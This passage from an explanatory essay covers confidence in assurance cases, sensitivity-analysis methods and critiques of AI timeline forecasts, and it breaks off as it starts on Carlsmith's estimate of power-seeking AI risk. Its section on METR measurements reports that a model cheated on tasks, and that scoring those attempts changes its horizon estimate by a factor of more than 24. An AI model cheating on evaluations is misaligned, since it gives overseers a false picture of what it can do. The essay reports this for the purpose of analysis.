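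Whether a conclusion needs all of its subclaims or only one can matter more than how the subclaims are correlated. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. If all three must be true, confidence in the conclusion lies between 0.55 and 0.8. If any one of them is enough, it is at least 0.9. A developer therefore has to settle which case applies before calculating anything. Presenting necessary claims as alternative lines of evidence would make a weak case look strong.

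The rules also penalise thoroughness, as Barrett and colleagues note, because every added claim with any doubt lowers the total. Part of that drop is justified, because the doubt existed before anyone wrote it down. *Assurance 2.0* allows assessors to adjust the result by hand, but this makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks for complicated dependencies. In a set of interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively. Only one viewed them positively, and that practitioner had used Bayesian networks.

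Murray and colleagues concede that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their own risk models. They argue that they can still make top-level claims with high confidence because they give each estimate a range and combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. This helps because a claim such as "we are 90% sure that yearly damage stays below a stated sum" doesn't require near-certainty about every step, while "the system poses no unacceptable risk" does if all the steps must hold. But if the simulation draws each input independently, it relies on the independence assumption that Barrett and colleagues criticise, and the 90% is only as reliable as that assumption.

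## Sensitivity analysis

A forecaster who finds a range of 10 to 32 months too wide to act on will want to know which input to study next. Sensitivity analysis can help, but the term covers two questions: how much the output changes when an input changes, and how much of the output's uncertainty comes from that input. In the timeline example, each extra month of doubling time adds 4 months to the forecast. That would still be true if the forecaster knew the doubling time to within a day, but the doubling time would then contribute almost nothing to the forecast's uncertainty.

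### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method moves one input at a time to each end of its range while holding the others at their best guesses. In the timeline example, varying the doubling time gave forecasts of 12 to 28 months. Varying the current horizon gives 15 to 25 months, because a horizon of 40 hours leaves 3 doublings and one of 10 hours leaves 5. Varying the target horizon also gives 15 to 25 months.

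This method changes only one input at a time. The upper ends of the three ranges add 8, 5 and 5 months to the best guess of 20, which suggests a latest date of 38 months. Interval propagation gave 42 because each of the two extra doublings also takes 2 months longer. Analysts call it an interaction when the effect of changing several inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

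Interactions can be much larger. In the risk example, raising one probability from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.00032 to the product. Adding five such increases to the original product gives 0.0019, but raising all five probabilities together gives 0.01024. Changing one input at a time can also miss an input's effect entirely. If a harm occurs only when two safeguards both fail, and both work in the starting case, then the failure of either one alone changes nothing. An analyst using this method would conclude that neither safeguard matters.

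Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain the problem geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If the possible inputs form a cube, changing one at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tried lie within a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. This matters little if the formula is a simple sum, because the effect of changing several inputs together is then the sum of their separate effects. Saltelli and colleagues agree that the method is adequate for linear models.

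A review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields found 57 (20%) that changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. For another 125 papers, the reviewers couldn't tell which method the analysts had used or whether the model was linear. Leaving those papers out raises the share to 37%, and counting them all as flawed raises it to 65%. The 20% figure is the safest, since an unclear description doesn't prove that the analysis was wrong.

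### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the output among the inputs while all of them vary. Each input has two:

first-order index = variance of (mean output given this input) / variance of output

total index = mean of (variance of output given all the other inputs) / variance of output

An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance we would expect to remove by learning that input's true value. Its total index is the share we would expect to remain if we learned every other input. When the inputs are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is the share of variance due to the input's interactions with other inputs.

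In the timeline example, the error formula gave contributions of 4.9 months from the doubling time and 3.0 months from each horizon. Squaring these contributions and dividing by the output's variance of 43.2 gives the first-order indices, about 55% for the doubling time and 21% for each horizon. The interaction between the doubling time and the horizons accounts for the remaining 2 to 3%.

| Input | Forecast when only this input varies (months) | First-order index | Total index |
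|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 12 to 28 | 55% | 57% |
| Current horizon | 15 to 25 | 21% | 23% |
| Target horizon | 15 to 25 | 21% | 23% |

Learning the doubling time would reduce the standard deviation of the forecast from 6.6 months to about 4.4, while learning the current horizon would reduce it only to about 5.8. The simpler method ranks the inputs correctly here because the inputs interact so little.

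A first-order sensitivity index can understate an input's importance when inputs interact. Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails independently on 10% of occasions. Each safeguard then has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. Learning whether one safeguard has failed would remove, on average, only 9% of the variance in whether harm occurs, but 91% would remain, on average, if that were the only thing left to learn.

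For a formula too complicated to solve by hand, simulation gives both indices. This program finds them for the doubling time:

```
repeat M times:
    draw all inputs; compute output A
    keep the doubling time, redraw the rest; compute output B
    return to the first draw, redraw only the doubling time;
        compute output C
first-order index = correlation between A and B
total index = average of (A - C)^2 / (2 * variance of A)
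```

Outputs A and B share only the doubling time, so they are correlated only to the extent that the doubling time determines them. With 10,000 runs, the first-order index has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

### Dividing the variance among correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares. Suppose the doubling time and the number of remaining doublings have a correlation of 0.5. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give formulas for a sum of two correlated normal inputs. These formulas give the following figures for the straight-line approximation of the timeline example.

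| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 78% | 28% | 53% |
| Number of doublings | 72% | 22% | 47% |
| Sum | 150% | 50% | 100% |

Learning the doubling time removes 78% of the variance because we also learn something about the number of doublings. For the same reason, learning only the number of doublings leaves just 28% of the variance. Both figures are correct, but neither column adds up to 100%, and the first-order indices now exceed the total ones. The program above also fails, because redrawing one input independently of the other would break the correlation.

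Shapley effects solve this with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If we learn the inputs one at a time, an input's Shapley effect is the variance that learning it removes, averaged over every possible order. The doubling time removes 78% of the variance if we learn it before the number of doublings and 28% if we learn it afterwards, so its Shapley effect is 53%.

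In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) recommend Shapley effects because these are never negative and always add up to the total variance, no matter how the inputs are correlated. An earlier extension of Sobol's approach to correlated inputs could give an input negative importance, ranking it below an input that the formula doesn't use at all.

Shapley effects can, however, give credit to an input that the forecast doesn't use. If a forecast depends only on the doubling time, but chip prices have a correlation of 0.5 with it, chip prices get a Shapley effect of 12.5%. That is reasonable for judging what we could learn from chip prices, but misleading for someone who plans to change the output by changing them. The total index of chip prices is zero, which shows that the formula doesn't need them. Exact Shapley effects also require calculations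 for every subset of the inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, so analysts usually sample random orderings of the inputs instead.

### Comparing whole distributions

Sobol indices and Shapley effects both measure uncertainty by variance, which gives a few extreme outcomes a lot of weight. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta index compares whole distributions instead. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) defines it as half the average distance between the output's ordinary probability curve and its curve when one input is fixed.

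To calculate delta for an input, we fix the input at one value, draw the output's new probability density curve and halve the area between it and the original curve. The result is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. We then average the results over all the values the input might take. In the timeline example, delta is about 0.33 for the doubling time and 0.17 for each horizon. These values needn't add up to 1 because they aren't shares of a whole.

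The delta index is useful because it stays the same whether we analyse an output or its logarithm, while Sobol indices can change. In the risk example, each probability has a first-order Sobol index of 14%, and about a third of the variance comes from interactions. If we analyse the logarithm of the product instead, each index is 20% and there are no interactions, even though the attack is the same. The delta index is about 0.16 in both cases. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes the same contrast but considers delta harder to interpret than Sobol's division of the variance.

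The delta index doesn't require independent inputs, and at least one published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks uses it to rank its inputs. Like Shapley effects, though, it has the drawback of giving an unused input a positive score if that input is correlated with one the formula uses.

### The value of information

An input can account for most of the variance in the final estimate without affecting any decision. The value of information about an input is how much better we would expect a decision to turn out if we learned the input's true value before deciding.

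Suppose an agency can spend $6 million on a testing facility. The facility will save $10 million if AI systems reach the target horizon before the equipment becomes obsolete in 24 months, and nothing otherwise. Using the independent inputs from the timeline example, the chance of reaching the target in time is about 74%. The expected saving is $7.4 million, so the agency should build the facility.

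If the agency could first learn the true doubling time, it would cancel the project if that time were longer than about 5.7 months, because the chance of success would then be below 60%. Avoiding those losses is worth about $0.6 million on average, which is the most the agency should pay for the information.

If the equipment lasted 36 months instead, the agency would cancel only if the doubling time exceeded 8.5 months. The chance of that is less than 1 in 500, and the information is worth roughly a thousand dollars. The doubling time accounts for 55% of the variance in both cases.

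Better tests could reduce the uncertainty about the current horizon, but not about the target horizon, which is a matter of definition. Once a reader chooses a target, its 21% share of the variance disappears, and the doubling time accounts for 71% of what remains.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model* shows how difficult it is to apply these ideas to published work. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model first estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system to produce scientific writing that expert judges can't distinguish from a human scientist's. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms to find the first year in which developers will have that much computation.

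The requirement depends on two inputs that nobody has measured well. One is the amount of text an expert must read to reliably recognise the AI system's work. The other is a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text human judges need than an ideal statistical reader. A higher slowdown factor makes the forecast date earlier, because a weaker system can then fool the judges.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested inputs and the scaling law, which is the model's fitted relationship between computation and performance. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's inputs for spending and algorithms with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The participants included superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and experts from several fields.

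| Change to the model | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range of slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 80% range of slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 2–5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much text before an expert can tell | 2033 | 2057 |
| Superforecasters' spending and algorithm inputs | 2036 | 2065 |
| Experts' spending and algorithm inputs | 2036 | 2052 |
| Corrected scaling law, in a separate version of the code | 2054 | 2044 |

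The starting medians differ because Epoch revised the model several times and the separate version used different assumptions, so only the size of each shift is informative.

Changing the slowdown factor produced the largest shift, 43 years, but that was the most extreme change Convergence Analysis tried. Among the inputs that Hadshar replaced, growth in spending mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Hadshar found that the current level of spending had very little effect. Epoch's 80% range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' 90% range was 6.4% to 11%. The tournament had no questions about the computation requirement, so these results don't show whether spending growth matters more than the slowdown factor.

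Changes in the other direction had much less effect. Convergence Analysis could not move the median earlier than 2025, because the model takes into account that the largest training runs so far had not produced transformative AI. Testing only changes that favour earlier arrival would therefore have made the forecast look stable.

In Epoch's latest results, the median arrival date is 2029, but 9% of the simulated runs don't reach the requirement by 2100. The variance of the arrival date, and therefore any Sobol indices computed from it, depends heavily on the year the analyst assigns to those runs. It would be better to analyse the probability of arrival by a given year, or to use the delta index.

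Epoch switched off the interactive version in March 2024. Later work has moved towards models in which AI speeds up AI research, which the Direct Approach leaves out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) presents one such model and describes GATE, an earlier one from Epoch. Epoch warns that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative conclusions. Formal sensitivity analysis has not always become more thorough as the models have become more complex. Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, based on a model by Tom Davidson, ranks the inputs, but Epoch itself calls the ranking superficial.

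### Inputs fixed at one value

The main limitation of all these indices is that an input fixed at one value gets no share of the uncertainty, however little anyone knows about it. If the forecaster in the timeline example fixed the doubling time at 5 months, each horizon would account for half of the variance and the doubling time for none. The shares would still add up to 100%, but the total variance would be less than half what it was before.

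The Direct Approach fixes several inputs, including current spending, the price of a top graphics processor at $5,000, and a 250-fold limit on how much faster specialised hardware can become. Hadshar's test suggests that fixing current spending did little harm. The hardware limit is harder to defend, because Epoch based it on a rough judgement of past gains from specialised chips. The Direct Approach also fixes the form of its model. Critics of AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025, objected to a similar choice, the fixed shape of its growth curves.

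Disagreement about a model's form can outweigh disagreement about its inputs. The Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures are 65% and 16%. Part of the gap comes from the direct question's definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. But Hadshar thinks it very likely that the participants would reject the model's assumptions, and ranking the model's inputs could not reveal that disagreement.

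A range that is too narrow causes a milder version of the same problem. If an overconfident expert gives the doubling time a 90% range of 4 to 6 months instead of 3 to 7, its share of the variance falls from 55% to 24%, below each horizon's 37%. The doubling time then appears to be the least important input, even though it most needs more research.

Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts may also deliberately narrow their input ranges when an honest calculation gives an embarrassingly wide result. They recommend estimating the total uncertainty before dividing it among the inputs, and checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. That check is much easier if the analyst lists every fixed input with a plausible range. The analyst can then let those inputs vary, rerun the model, and see whether the ranking changes.

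## AI timeline forecasts and uncertainty about the model itself

A model's form is harder to vary than its inputs, because every run of a simulation uses the formulas its builder wrote. Timeline forecasts help show how much the choice of formulas matters, because their builders have revised them several times and explained the changes.

### Two earlier models

In 2020, Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. She used a method called biological anchors, which estimates the computation needed for training by comparison with a biological process, such as a brain's activity from birth to adulthood. She considered six hypotheses and gave each a wide probability distribution and a weight. The three based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain together had 65% of the weight. The hypothesis based on the computation in one human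 lifetime had 5%, and those based on the size of the genome and the computation done by evolution had 10% each. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the six was enough.

Cotra used a single best-guess curve for each of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and tried optimistic and pessimistic curves separately. She therefore did not have to specify correlations between these inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050.

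Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the computation requirement and added a feedback loop: AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which speeds it up. One of the model's main inputs is the gap in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) between a system that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them. Epoch AI ran the model on 10,000 draws of its inputs, then again with a more aggressive distribution for the computation requirement.

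With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and according to AI Futures Project, using the new data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about ten years reflects parameter uncertainty, since the formulas stayed the same.

### The AI 2027 simulation

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), uses simulations to forecast when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

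Their simpler method resembles the timeline example but extrapolates much further. It uses time horizons at an 80% success rate. Lifland's inputs were as follows.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 15 minutes | none |
| Required horizon | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
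| Lead of internal systems over released ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

A year here means 2,000 hours of work. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real projects. He raised his estimate to ten years because METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because many of the people METR timed were not top experts. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.

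In outline, the program is:

```
repeat many times:
    draw the inputs
    choose a curve: 45% steady, 45% quickening, 10% slowing
    doublings = log2(required horizon / 15 minutes)
    months = time for that many doublings on the chosen curve
    add the extra time to become fast and cheap enough
    shorten the total, because AI speeds up AI research
    subtract the lead of internal systems
```

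On the steady curve, every doubling takes equally long. On the quickening curve, which Lifland and Jurkovic call superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

months = doubling time × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

On the slowing curve, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. The table shows the wait under each curve when the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, without the other adjustments.

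| Required horizon | Doublings | Steady (months) | Quickening (months) | Slowing (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 | 64 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 45 | never |

Lifland's range for the required horizon spans a factor of 14,400, but on the quickening curve, moving from one end of that range to the other adds only 13 months to the forecast. Switching from the steady curve to the quickening one shortens the forecast by 36 months at his median. The curve's shape matters this much because the extrapolation is long. Over only four doublings, as in the timeline example, the steady, quickening and slowing curves give 20, 17 and 23 months when the first doubling takes 5 months on each.

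The simulation then speeds up research as the superhuman coder gets closer. Lifland's median estimate was that such a system would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. With all the steps included, his median arrival date was August 2027, with an 80% range of October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland and Jurkovic's more complex method starts from the date when AI systems reach a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. The time for one gap comes from a time-horizon calculation. The times for the other six, which include handling large codebases and working without outside feedback, follow lognormal distributions. Lifland and Jurkovic use a Gaussian copula to set a correlation of 0.7 between the gap times, because they reason that if one ability is hard to achieve, the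 others probably are too.

Lifland's medians for the six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months. The ranges are so wide that the mean of the total is about 68 months. If the gaps were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 100 months, but the correlation between them raises it to about 146 months. These figures leave out the speed-up from AI research. The method gave Lifland a median of December 2028 and an 80% range from December 2025 to after 2050.

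### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* concentrates on the quickening curve. The author, a computational physicist, points out that the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after the doubling time divided by the 10% rate. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, that is 45 months after the start, whatever the current and required horizons are. A reader tested this by changing the current horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

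Lifland replied, in a later addition to the forecast, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of the quickening curve, because the case for it is stronger when horizons are already long. This is reasonable, but it makes one input depend on the other, which the original program didn't do. His May 2025 revision added such a dependence by making the quickening more likely to begin as horizons grow.

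Another objection is that the simulation fixed two numbers that nobody knew exactly. METR's estimate of the current horizon had visible error bars, and the 10% rate had no stated justification. For a required horizon of 10 years, a rate of 5% gives 51 months, 10% gives 37 and 20% gives 22. Lifland accepted the point about the rate and replaced the fixed value with a distribution, which moved the median by only one month. But uncertainty in both directions can widen a range a lot without moving its median, so the small shift doesn't show that the original range was wide enough.

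titotal also argues that the data can't identify the curve. He fitted two formulas with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and the fits were almost equally good. Extended into the future, one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in the same year. Adding parameters makes this worse, and by his count the full version of the simpler method has nine.

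The data barely constrain the choice of curve, so it depends on conceptual arguments. *Timelines Forecast* suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes that the original reasoning was underdeveloped but concludes that the quickening curve deserved a probability above 45%. It gives two reasons. First, an AI system that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and only a quickening trend reaches an infinite horizon in finite time. Second, long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that masters these skills at one length should soon manage much longer tasks.

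The argument from infinite horizons is about where the trend ends. It doesn't imply any particular rate for the next few years, since a steady trend that suddenly broke upwards in 2035 would fit it equally well. *Timelines Forecast* similarly cautions that the argument may be weak evidence for the range of horizons being forecast. The argument from general skills is relevant to the rate, but it doesn't support 10% over other values.

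A model can also fail by describing the past badly. titotal ran the simulation backwards and found that it made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The mismatch came largely from a programming error in how the speed-up grew over time. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the intended formula gave 1.87 halfway, but the program gave 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median forecast about nine months later. The quickening curve then matched past data much better, and the steady one matched it worse. The forecasters call the good match lucky because they hadn't checked it before publication.

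titotal ends with six curves that all arguably fit the data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some points. They reach Lifland's required horizon at dates from mid-2026 to 2035, except for one that levels off and never reaches it. The forecasters agree with this part of the critique. Their defence is that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to start law school relies on some view of AI timelines, even if only by ignoring the subject, and they think a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

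That is a better reason for building the model than for the width of the published range. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. On the uncertainty in the curve, titotal has the stronger argument. But his critique doesn't show that an early date is implausible, and several of his six curves produce one.

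### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a new model. Its main milestone is an automated coder, a system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. In the model, computing power and human labour produce research, and research raises effective compute. The model uses METR's trend only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. As coding becomes more automated, research speeds up, though a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.

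A later part of the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. AI Futures Project samples the parameters in a Monte Carlo simulation and specifies a correlation between how quickly coding ability and research taste improve. The correlation affects the results. Later progress speeds up at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Multiplying the separate probabilities of an early arrival and a sharp speedup would therefore underestimate the chance of both.

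Only some of the parameter values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions.

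The forecast still depends on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the steady trend also has a doubling time of about 4 months, as recent data suggest, the forecast is 2030. Kokotajlo hesitates to keep the other parameters unchanged in such a test, because the horizon an automated coder needs depends on how one interprets "horizon", and that interpretation changes with the curve.

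The forecasts moved in the opposite direction in early 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. They changed these parameters mostly in response to new measurements.

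### Did the earlier range cover the change?

With median parameters for both methods, the AI Futures Model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the older time-horizon method gave September 2028 on its steady curve and January 2027 on its accelerating curve. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference between the new forecast and the accelerating one as follows.

| Change | Delay |
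|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input to research | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Other parameter updates | about 1 year |

About three of the five years come from the treatment of AI research, mostly from a change in the model's structure. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Every run shared this assumption, so adding more runs or widening the ranges of the listed inputs would not have shown its effect.

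Even so, the new date of December 2031 falls inside Lifland's original 80% range of October 2025 to 2039. If the waiting time was roughly lognormal above its median, that date was at about the 77th percentile of Lifland's old forecast. Jurkovic's range also included it, but ended in 2033. By this test, the old ranges were wide enough to include the new date despite a large structural error, perhaps because the inputs also had wide ranges.

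That test is lenient, though, because December 2031 is only the middle of a wide distribution. A stricter test is how much of the new distribution lies outside the old range. Lifland's new median of late 2030 and 90th percentile of 2062 imply, again assuming a lognormal wait, roughly a quarter of the probability after 2039, compared with 10% in the old forecast. This comparison favours the old forecast, because the new figures are for the automated coder, an easier milestone. The old range therefore covered the new median, but its upper tail was too short, at least in the same forecaster's view eight months later.

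The new model also gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old median. This shows how far a change of model can move a forecast when the world has changed much less. It doesn't show which forecast is right, since the event hasn't happened.

### Uncertainty in the measured horizon

All of these models except Cotra's and Davidson's start from METR's measurements. METR's confidence intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they leave out uncertainty about choices that stay the same in every sample. In March 2026, METR reviewed its modelling assumptions and made a correction that lowered its horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. In the timeline example, lowering the current horizon by 20% adds about a third of a doubling, or 1.6 months.

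The treatment of cheating can matter far more. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting such an attempt as a failure lowers the horizon even though the model might have managed the task honestly, while counting it as a success raises the horizon by crediting the model with work it didn't do. METR's test has few very long tasks, so rescoring a small number of attempts can greatly change where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

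The table puts each figure into the timeline example, with a target of 320 hours and a doubling time of 5 months.

| Current horizon (hours) | Doublings remaining | Months until target |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 71 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 270 | 0.2 | 1 |

The highest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, under a single scoring rule, is only about 12 times the lower end. Each of the three estimates also has sampling error, and the two higher ones are far above 16 hours, the level beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

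It is better to choose the scoring rule that fits the question than to draw one at random in each run and combine these figures into a single distribution. A forecast of when companies can hand over long projects should give no credit for cheating, while someone worried about what a system could do if it stopped cheating may want a higher figure. If the purpose is unclear, the forecaster can report a separate result for each rule, as with the two target horizons in the probability box.

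### Weighting several models

The usual way to include structural uncertainty is to build several models, give each a weight and choose one at random in each run. Lifland and Jurkovic did this with their three curves, and Cotra with her six hypotheses. The variance of the combined forecast is

variance = weighted average of the models' variances + weighted variance of the models' means

The second term comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% probability to the model in the timeline example, with a mean of 20 months, and 30% to a rival model with a mean of 40 months, both normal with a standard deviation of 6.6 months. The combined distribution has a mean of 26 months, a standard deviation of 11.3 months and a 90% range of about 10 to 46 months.

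A common mistake is to average the models' answers within each run. If the two sets of draws are independent, this gives the same mean of 26 months but a standard deviation of only 5 months and a 90% range of about 18 to 34 months. That range is narrower than either model's own, and about 80% of the rival model's probability lies above 34 months.

In a delayed second-quarter update for 2026, AI Futures Project moved from one way of estimating the automated coder's requirements to a weighted mixture of three. One still uses time horizons, and another uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simplified version of this method is a short chain of estimates:

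months until automated coder = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Subtracting 1 from each uplift leaves only the speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give about 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, increases the result only to 25 months. This supports the group's view that choosing a target is less of a problem here than with time horizons, where any target from a month to a century could be defended.

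The current uplift is much less certain, so the method replaces uncertainty about the target with uncertainty about the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study whose result METR believes was too low because of who took part. With that value, the wait is 44 months. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4, which shortens the wait to 13 months, though employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

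All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement would be strong evidence if the methods' errors were independent, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the methods share one model of how effective compute grows. AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

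A model from another group is a better check, though not an independent one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds the AI Futures Model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification. It also identifies two major uncertainties in such models: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. If the usual assumptions about either are wrong, the simple and complex models can both be wrong.

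Most of these models have no past outcomes to score, so forecasters have to weight them by judgment, and two versions of one idea can get too much combined weight just because someone built both. The mixture also leaves out any model that nobody has written. Reserving some weight for "none of these", as Cotra did, is more honest, but that weight isn't assigned to any dates. If a forecaster gives 15% to a curve that never reaches the target, the mixture's 90th percentile becomes "never", regardless of what the other models predict.

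### Widening a range by past errors

A forecaster can instead widen the range to reflect how wrong similar models have been. The outcomes aren't known yet, so the forecaster has to use revisions in place of errors. When Lifland's first model appeared, its median was 2.3 years away. The AI Futures Model put the same milestone 6.7 years after the first model appeared, or 2.9 times as far away. Davidson's model gave 2040 in 2023, and corrected inputs moved that to about 2030, which shortens the wait from 2023 by a factor of 2.4.

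If errors of this size multiply the wait in the timeline example and are independent of the errors in its inputs, the 90% range grows from about 10–32 months to about 4–110 months. That range could be far too wide, because two revisions are hardly enough to estimate a distribution and both models extrapolated much further than the example's four doublings. It could also be too narrow for a longer forecast, because revisions show only the mistakes people have found so far. The calculation also double-counts some uncertainty, since Davidson's revision came from inputs that already had ranges.

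Past errors don't always point in one direction. Lifland delayed his 2025 forecasts to allow for unknown mistakes, and later said he was glad he had because the new model also gave later dates, though this only checks one forecast against another. A few months afterwards, new measurements moved his median earlier. Brendan Halstead, who joined the second-quarter update, mostly reduced the model's confidence instead. He lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because the model's figures felt too confident.

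Adjustments like Halstead's are easy to understand, but others cannot reproduce them, so it helps when a forecaster publishes the model's result next to the adjusted one, as this group does. Since the second-quarter update, the group's adjusted forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about this condition, though some of its forecasters were already assuming it. The forecast range therefore excludes a government-imposed slowdown, and a reader who expects one has to add the delay separately.

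## Catastrophe estimates that multiply conditional probabilities

The timeline models forecast when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Estimates of whether such systems will then cause a catastrophe usually multiply several conditional probabilities, as in the risk example. In the best-known case, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070.

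### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect them. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

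| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
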